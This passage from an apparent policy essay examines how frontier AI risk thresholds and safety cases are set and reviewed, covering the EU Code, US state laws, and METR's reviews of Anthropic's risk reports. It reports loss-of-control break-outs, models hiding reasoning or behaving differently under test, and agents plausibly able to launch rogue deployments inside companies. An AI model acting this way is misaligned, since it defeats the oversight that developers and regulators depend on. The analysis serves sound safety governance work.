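A moving baseline can also hide growing risk. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the other's latest, and each releases four models a year. After a year and eight releases, the risk could have grown by a factor of 1.1^8, or about 2.1, even though every release passed its test. Researchers call this the "boiling frog" effect. A fixed baseline, such as the world before such models existed, would reveal the increase.

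Several frameworks allowed comparisons of this kind in 2025. In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so it would not apply if other companies' models could enable the same attack.

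A serious argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already get everything they need from a rival, a company that holds back loses customers without protecting anybody. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the related point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The argument is sound if the rival has no safeguards at all. It is much weaker if the rival's safeguards are only worse. Suppose a rival's model lets 20% of attackers through and the company's own lets 5% through. If the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets help with probability

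1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24%

If the company relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, the share of attackers who get help rises to 1 − (0.80 × 0.80), or 36%. That is an increase of half, although the company is now no worse than its competitor. A company that wants to rely on such a clause should therefore have to estimate the total risk before and after the change.

Comparing a model with others does have legitimate uses. Under the Code, a company need not protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model, and a reviewer can check the comparison.

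### Commitment 4 of the EU Code

Commitment 4 is the part of the Code about acceptable risk. It sets out what a signatory has to do:

1. For each risk, define tiers that are measurable and based on what models can do. The company may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.
2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
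3. Justify why using them in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
4. Apply them with a safety margin, which allows for later improvements in the model, for tests that miss some of its abilities, and for safeguards that fail.
5. Proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company restricts or withdraws the model, or does not release it, and then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

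Requiring a tier that the model has not reached is a good rule because the company must then write down a test before it has a model that might fail. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The safety margin is also useful, since Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave one out.

The provider, however, chooses the tiers, the margin and the meaning of "acceptable". It must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but an estimate of "moderate" is enough under the Code. Unlike the FAA's guidance, the Code gives no figure to compare the estimate with.

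The reviewer, the AI Office, also sees the criteria late. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and give the Office access within five business days of confirming it, so the Office may see the criteria as little as about a week before launch. The Office is notified of the criteria but has no approval step in which to refuse them.

Companies can also change their criteria. The Code requires them to review their frameworks at least once a year and to log how and why they changed them. The log would show whether a company had raised a threshold soon after a model crossed it. It would not prevent the change, but the new framework would still have to be state of the art, and the AI Office could object afterwards.

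### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A regulation on how the Commission uses these powers followed on 10 August. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how companies give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings and see the case file. The Commission wrote these rules alone and fixed them before opening a case.

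On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on large-scale risks. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office was also asking about external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

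The summer's break-outs soon became the main subject. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Euronews, as relayed by Constantin, the Office had judged the documents insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its requests, and Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

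The Office showed that it can reject evidence when it called the documents insufficient. Its known questions so far concern security, testing and monitoring, and it has not publicly ruled on whether any company's definition of acceptable risk is good enough. To make such a ruling, it would need experts who could challenge the companies' experts. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 safety staff out of 200.

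### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover models they use only internally. The legislature defined the harm but left the thresholds to the companies. It set no maximum probability, and a risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material".

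New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian law and set its start date as 1 January 2027. It too relies on frameworks that developers write and publish, and it does not set a capability threshold.

SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine also gives companies an incentive to make weaker promises, because "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". Most of the frameworks already used the weaker wording about pausing before the law took effect.

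### Should companies choose their own criteria?

The argument for letting companies set and change their own criteria is that the science is young. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a model will escape human control, so any number a regulator demanded would be a guess. A threshold that seemed sensible in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong ability. Companies know their models best, and if changing a criterion took years of consultation, the new one would be obsolete before anyone used it.

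Stelling and colleagues' results partly support this. They scored a hypothetical framework that combined the best clause any company had written on each criterion. It scored only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, so there was little good practice to copy. On governance, which includes risk committees, audits and protection for staff who report problems, it scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, so although the science is young enough to excuse a company for not giving a probability, that hardly excuses it for not having an auditor.

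The case against is that a threshold chosen by the company is only a proposal, and under the starting-point rule the company cannot present it as an accepted premise when nobody else has accepted it. The company can also change the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating" research.

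Such changes may be reasonable if, for example, a company has learned that its number was meaningless or follows a stricter rule internally. But neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was reasonable. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was removing its commitment to pause unilaterally. The explanation let others dispute its reasons but did not give them a say in the decision.

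The argument from immature science supports revisable criteria, but it does not show that the company should revise them. Electric aircraft engines were also new technology, and the FAA, not magniX, wrote the special conditions for them. AI is harder because models change faster than engines and the AI Office has fewer specialists, so companies will probably have to draft the criteria for some time. A reviewer could still accept or reject each draft before the tests begin.

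By that standard, frontier AI has some agreed rules of procedure, at least among companies that have signed the Code, and partial starting points on most other matters. It has no agreed level of tolerable risk.

| Matter | What exists in writing | Who wrote it | Fixed before the result? | Can a reviewer reject it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | EU rules on access, experts and replies | European Commission | Yes | Companies can contest findings under them | Exists |
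| Shared assumptions | A common list of dangers, but few scenarios or premises | Companies and the EU | The compulsory risks are | Not one by one | Partial |
| Operating context | Expected uses, with internal testing in dispute | Companies | Before release, but as a forecast | Only through enforcement | Partial |
| Evidence standard | "State of the art", and access for outside evaluators | The Code's drafters and companies | The methods are, but not the strength of the result | The AI Office has found documents insufficient | Partial |
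| Severity of harm | Several conflicting definitions | Companies and California | Yes | Only the statutory definition binds anyone else | Partial |
| Tolerable probability | Nothing | Nobody | No | There is nothing to reject | Missing |

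## What happened when outsiders reviewed frontier AI safety arguments?

An outsider can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion even without an agreed level of tolerable risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times since 2025. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR publishes an assessment of the argument. Unlike a regulator, METR cannot compel Anthropic to hand over documents or hold back a model, and it sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

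| Review | Settled beforehand | Left open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The kinds of harm, access to the unredacted report, and how to judge redactions | How complex a task the main claims covered, and which evidence was essential | METR agrees that the risk is low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The model, and access to the unredacted report | How many problems Anthropic's tests had to catch | METR agrees that the risk is very low, but finds several supporting claims weak |
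| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Access to a private supplement, and Anthropic's right to veto publication | How small "very low" is, and whether outside evidence counted | METR agrees that the risk is very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | METR reads one internal report, and Anthropic may veto publication | How reliably Anthropic's methods had to detect a higher risk | METR's best guess is that the risk is low, but the report cannot confidently rule out misalignment |

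### The pilot of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their work as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. They examined the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

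Of the four reviews, this one came closest to having an opening stage. Anthropic listed nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as leaking secrets or distorting safety research. It focused on evidence available up to 20 August 2025, when it sent METR a draft (Anthropic, 2025). It also asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria, listed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025): what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the public reasons for removing it were sound, whether the balance with openness was fair, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's own objections.

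METR also wrote its own "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions it expected to rely on, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that METR had received all the information that researchers would consider essential. The checklist is much like the material entries in the shuttle's record, except that the public can read the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

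Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which is poor evidence of the model's intentions if training has discouraged it from writing certain things down. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, both sides would have agreed on a doubtful premise.

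METR was less able to test the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen what their employer had written, but completed only one interview before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak support for ten assumptions.

Some of the remaining disagreements were about wording. One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR could not tell how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply, and thought the claim did not cover simpler reasoning about misaligned goals. It suggested defining complexity by the length of the task. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it failed. Both sides would then have known when to reopen the argument.

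An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the final version lists 12. Anthropic had addressed many of the original 23 by revising its report. Before publication, Anthropic could also check the review, on the informal understanding that it would look for confidential information and not approve the conclusions, and it made no changes to the text.

### Two versions of one report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. The company had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy would not depend on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". This is a sensible way to handle a premise that is hard to settle, because doing the extra work anyway meant Anthropic didn't have to prove that the model was below a threshold.

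Anthropic's sabotage risk report changed while METR was reviewing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, the one METR originally received. METR also reviewed a version it received on 3 March, but recommended that readers use the first review. Without a rule that reviewers judge the version they first received, a company could improve its argument during the review and then present the verdict on the improved version as a verdict on the original.

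METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its main objection was to Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

Neither side had a figure for how much misbehaviour such an assessment needed to catch. In the pilot, METR had recommended measuring something similar by running Anthropic's monitors on deliberately misaligned models, or on incidents people had already found. The two sides could have agreed, for instance, that the assessment must catch 19 of 20 known problems. This would not have measured how well it catches unknown ones, but METR would have had a result to examine.

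METR was also more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The review of May 2026 concerned a different danger, that AI could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines an argument with three main steps:

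1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields of research.
3. Therefore there is only a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model from Anthropic, will cause a catastrophe by automating research, whatever the field.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer show what it couldn't do. The first step therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

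The lowest answer covered every probability up to 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Surveying more than 16 people would not have made the answers more precise. METR recommended adding an option closer to "very low", such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

In Anthropic's defence, a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher is not a 40% chance of catastrophe. If only one in a hundred models with this ability would contribute to a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.4%, which might well count as very low. But Anthropic would have had to defend the one-in-a-hundred figure, and its argument relied on the model lacking the ability.

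Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

If employees had different thresholds in mind, the question needed a clearer definition. If they changed their minds, the definition may have been fine, but Anthropic offered a chance to reconsider only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may have had a harder threshold in mind than the one Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them. Anthropic could have decided before the survey to follow up with everyone or with a random selection.

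METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor issue. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It had seen only summaries of the conversations.

### The missing answer and the missing word

One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, which METR listed as a significant issue in its original review. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

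Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. The omission was minor, but it changed the claim, because an employee might doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still expect larger ones to work. Comparing the wordings literally, as in the identification procedure of pragma-dialectics, would have caught the difference.

METR gave Anthropic two reviews on 27 April 2026. The original assessed the report as it stood and listed five significant issues and four minor ones. The updated review assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest", so METR removed one significant issue and one minor one. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

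### Which disputes could an earlier agreement have prevented?

The table applies the idea of an opening stage to METR's objections.

| Dispute | What was missing | Would an earlier agreement have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | A figure for "very low", and a standard for the evidence | Yes |
| The survey had only 16 responses | A minimum sample | Yes |
| The survey's title and wording invited reassuring answers | An agreed questionnaire | Yes |
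| Five employees gave new answers | A definition of the threshold, and a rule for follow-ups | Mostly |
| Anthropic misdescribed two details of the survey | Nothing. The summary was inaccurate | No, but a check against the original answers and questions would catch it |
| AI research stands in for all other research | A shared premise, with reasons | Only in part |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Agreement on whether such surveys count | No |
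| Research could speed up dangerously without full automation | A shared account of the danger | No |
| Evidence from outside the report decided the verdict | A rule on what METR was judging | Yes |

The dispute about the questionnaire would have been easy to prevent. The questionnaire opened with the statement that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" a stricter level of its safety policy. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought both might nudge employees towards low estimates. If METR had seen the questions before the employees did, it could have pointed this out in a day.

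An agreement would have helped less with the premise that dangerous automation would appear first in AI research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing several fields. The parties could have agreed that Anthropic had to defend the premise. They would still have needed somebody who knew the other fields, and METR acknowledged that it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

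METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys that rely on employees' judgement. Agreeing beforehand to accept such a survey would have made the review go more smoothly, but it would not have made the employees better at forecasting. Boeing and the FAA had a similar agreement about how quickly pilots react.

The dispute about partial automation was also about the world. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of AI research. METR replied that AI might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction, and that research could still become much faster. Suppose the people's share takes 10% of the time that a project takes now, and AI does the rest almost instantly. The project then takes a tenth of the time:

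1 / 0.10 = 10 times as fast

The real gain might be much smaller, for example because experiments need scarce computing power. An opening stage could have raised this question, but the answer depends on how research works. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, the only one of the five main claims that METR did not agree with.

### What was METR grading?

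METR used its own scale in these reviews. For each major claim, it judged the quality of the reasoning, whether Anthropic had presented enough information, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It classed a problem as "critical" only if the problem was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

This definition explains why METR found no critical issues in the May review, even though it wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of research. Without such evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical.

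On this scale, a poor argument for a true conclusion can never have a critical flaw. Suppose the shuttle's contractor tests the brakes with a broken stopwatch, but the assessor knows from evidence in another city that the same brakes work. The assessor may reasonably believe the brakes are safe, but the contractor's test is still worthless, and a reader who sees only the grade will not learn this.

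The two sides had not agreed whether METR was judging the claim "the risk is very low" or "this report shows that the risk is very low". METR judged both, and its summary states both conclusions clearly, though separate grades would have been clearer.

The difference matters when a company decides whether to release a model. Months of uneventful public use were good evidence by May, but that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. If Anthropic had only the report's argument at that point, METR's verdict means that the release turned out well, not that Anthropic had shown beforehand that it would. However, METR reports that Anthropic had further internal evidence suggesting a lower risk, such as examples of the model's mistakes.

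The review also took nine weeks from the first private documents to publication. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### From "very low" to "low"

METR's reviews of October 2025 and May 2026 attach no probability to "low" or "very low". METR comes closest to defining "very low" when it suggests that "under 1%" would be closer to the term than "under 50%" was. That suggestion was for a survey about capabilities and did not set a limit on the risk of catastrophe.

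The two labels were also applied to the same risk. In the pilot review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and in the main text that it was "very low". In the report that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic described the risk from automated research as "low for the time being" and then as "very low". Readers could therefore disagree about what the rating was. When the next report appeared in August, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said this rating had stayed at "low", although METR had reviewed a claim of "very low" that spring.

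Risk can also change a lot while its label stays the same. Anthropic called the overall risk for Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the risk could rise ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, and still be called "very low".

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had already warned in the Mythos Preview report that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. It had also found errors in its own work that it considered tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

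One premise of the older argument was also becoming harder to defend. In the pilot, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on difficult tasks that took more than tens of minutes. By early 2026, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR was measuring agents that could handle tasks of two days or more.

Anthropic also wrote in August that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The new label may therefore reflect greater caution as well as greater risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change comes from each, because there is no boundary between the two categories.

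The August report contains many more verbal probabilities. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four lines of support, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each figure is what a person who began at even odds would conclude from that line alone. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and 0.67. If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are

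0.25 × 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.028

or a probability of about 3%. If all four lines share one blind spot, the probability might stay near 20%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the parties need to agree on how to combine such judgements as well as on what each word means. An aircraft manufacturer has the same problem with two control channels that might fail together.

### The review of October 2026

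The review of the August report's misalignment section had clear but narrow terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes and did not change its conclusions.

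Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt concerns a missing evidence standard. A reassuring result is informative only if the method would probably have given a different result in a dangerous case. Suppose a method reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees the result "low risk" should put the chance that the risk really is low at

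0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The result has changed little. Anthropic and METR could have agreed on how often a method must detect a fault, and tested the method on models with known faults. They might still have disagreed about whether unknown faults resemble known ones.

METR and Anthropic also reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons, so they may not agree about the next model. If it is much more capable, METR's main reason no longer holds, but Anthropic may still consider its safeguards sufficient.

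METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these gave METR the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, so readers at least know that the public report was too reassuring on this point.

A review can also miss a problem that falls outside its scope. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. The Next Web reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats over the eleven months ending in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August. A reviewer might not have found the gap, but somebody has to check a premise like "the filters are running" against the system, as the Nimrod accident showed.

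### When the reviewer chooses the question

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR itself chose to examine the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed all four over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

METR organised the evidence by whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause such harm. It tested internal models and read private documents, then wrote a confidential report for each company. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which private evidence METR might disclose but had no editorial control. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at a company's request, apart from exceptions noted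 in the report.

METR concluded that agents in that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. According to URIBurner's summary, METR's scope did not include less direct ways AI could undermine human control.

This arrangement solved one of the problems in the Anthropic reviews, because no company could choose the claim or wording that suited it. Readers could also compare four companies using the same definitions. But METR now carried the burden of proof for its own claim, and nobody had the formal role of doubting it. The word "plausibly" is also no more exact than "very low". Starting points that a reviewer chooses alone are still not shared, although a reviewer has less to gain from choosing convenient ones than a company does.

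### Anthropic's case for private access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to study the private evidence and publish their reasoning. It also wants these evaluators to be independent, and holds that they should not own shares in the company they assess.

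From October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. METR had wanted to end the general veto since at least the spring. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

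Anthropic's readiness to revise its reports counts in its favour, as does its discovery in August 2026 of an incident it had missed. It had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests to find the three break-ins it disclosed in July. While gathering records to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some records, and found a fourth incident among them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a much wider search then found no others of similar severity. Preparing evidence for a reviewer can reveal a mistake before the reviewer reads anything.

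Greater access has made the evidence harder for the public to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

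Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against relying on an evaluator's judgement alone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views, which is also how they can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. Anthropic's concern about competitors is also reasonable, since information that speeds up a rival could increase the risk. But if most of the best evidence is secret, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

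A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold was in writing, but deciding whether a model had crossed it still depended on interpretation.

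### What if METR had disagreed?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

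The reviews give some reason to doubt the first objection. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and its report far from adequate in October, even though Anthropic could have blocked both reviews. Social ties could still have softened METR's judgement, and nobody else could check that judgement against the private evidence.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the new arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But a bank's supervisor has legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw. Anthropic has promised to work with outside evaluators, both on its own and by signing a White House accord with other companies. Breaking that promise would damage its reputation, which gives METR some influence but not the power to stop a release.

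In all these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk, even when it rejected the argument. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was too high, or how the two would decide what "too high" means.

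## What can be done when the parties share too little to begin?

If METR and Anthropic ever disagreed about what "too high" means, they might lack the shared premises and rules needed to argue about it. According to pragma-dialectics, parties who find too little common ground in the opening stage can't resolve their difference by argument, so there is no point in entering the argumentation stage. Two friends can then drop the subject, but a transport office still has to approve or reject a permit application.

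### Fogelin's argument

Some disagreements may be like this by nature. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argues for this in roughly five steps:

1. To argue is to offer grounds that the other person accepts, and that support the claim together with other things they accept.
2. Arguing therefore needs a background of shared beliefs and preferences, and shared ways of settling disputes.
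3. In some disagreements, the two sides clash over this background itself.
4. Stating the background openly does not help, because each of the clashing beliefs belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support one another.
5. Therefore the conditions for argument are missing, and argument cannot resolve these disagreements.

The first two steps fit everyday experience. Two people who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit can look it up in a record book, but they can't settle the matter if one of them distrusts record books in general.

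Fogelin's example for the third step is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that people suffered prejudice as members of a group, so the group has a claim against the group that wronged it. Both sides can accept all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin sees no way to adjudicate that disagreement, which leaves only persuasion by means other than reasons. He does not claim that such disagreements are common.

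### Replies to Fogelin

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, objects that people can share enough to argue without sharing enough to settle the argument. People have argued about quotas for years, some of them very well, so they evidently share enough to argue. Lugg also thinks that common ground often results from argument, as opponents expose weaknesses in each other's views, revise their own, and may gradually move closer.

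This is a good reply if the parties have decades to resolve their dispute. It is less useful to a reviewer with a deadline, since Lugg also saw no satisfactory way to resolve the quota dispute at the time.

Other critics question the inference that if argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement, reason cannot either. A 2005 reply co-written by the philosopher Larry Wright separates the two claims and treats the one about reason as much more radical. For example, an assessor who distrusts remote supervision might change her mind after a week in the shuttle's control room, although nobody there has argued with her. Godden and Brenner, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, discuss cases where they think reason does help to resolve a deep disagreement.

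Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, also argues that rational resolution is possible. Henderson (2020) examines one possible resolution, in which both sides suspend judgement. This would not be neutral in a safety review, because the contractor has the burden of proof and the shuttle would get no permit.

### Deep or merely stubborn?

Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties can tell whether their disagreement is deep. Anger is a poor guide, because a disagreement can be heated, or even impossible to settle, without being deep. Fogelin describes a pig-headed person as someone who rejects reasons that he would accept if he had less at stake. The following test draws on that description and on Fogelin's marks of a deep disagreement.

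| Question | Stubborn | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Does the party accept the same kind of reason where it has nothing to gain? | Yes | No |
| Has the party answered ordinary criticisms, such as vagueness or bias? | No | Yes |
| Would the dispute survive full agreement on the facts? | Only because someone ignores them | Yes |
| What else would the party have to give up along with its premise? | Little | A whole way of thinking |

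A contractor is being stubborn if it accepts a statistical method for a rival's shuttle but rejects the same method for its own. The contractor may, however, have a deep disagreement with a resident who believes that only a human should be allowed to make a decision that could kill someone. Better brakes will not change the resident's mind, and the resident would presumably object to driverless trains for the same reason.

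The parties can hardly apply this test until they have tried ordinary argument, because the second question is about how they respond to criticism. They should also consider a third possibility, that they disagree about a fact nobody can check yet.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project.

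Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

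| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
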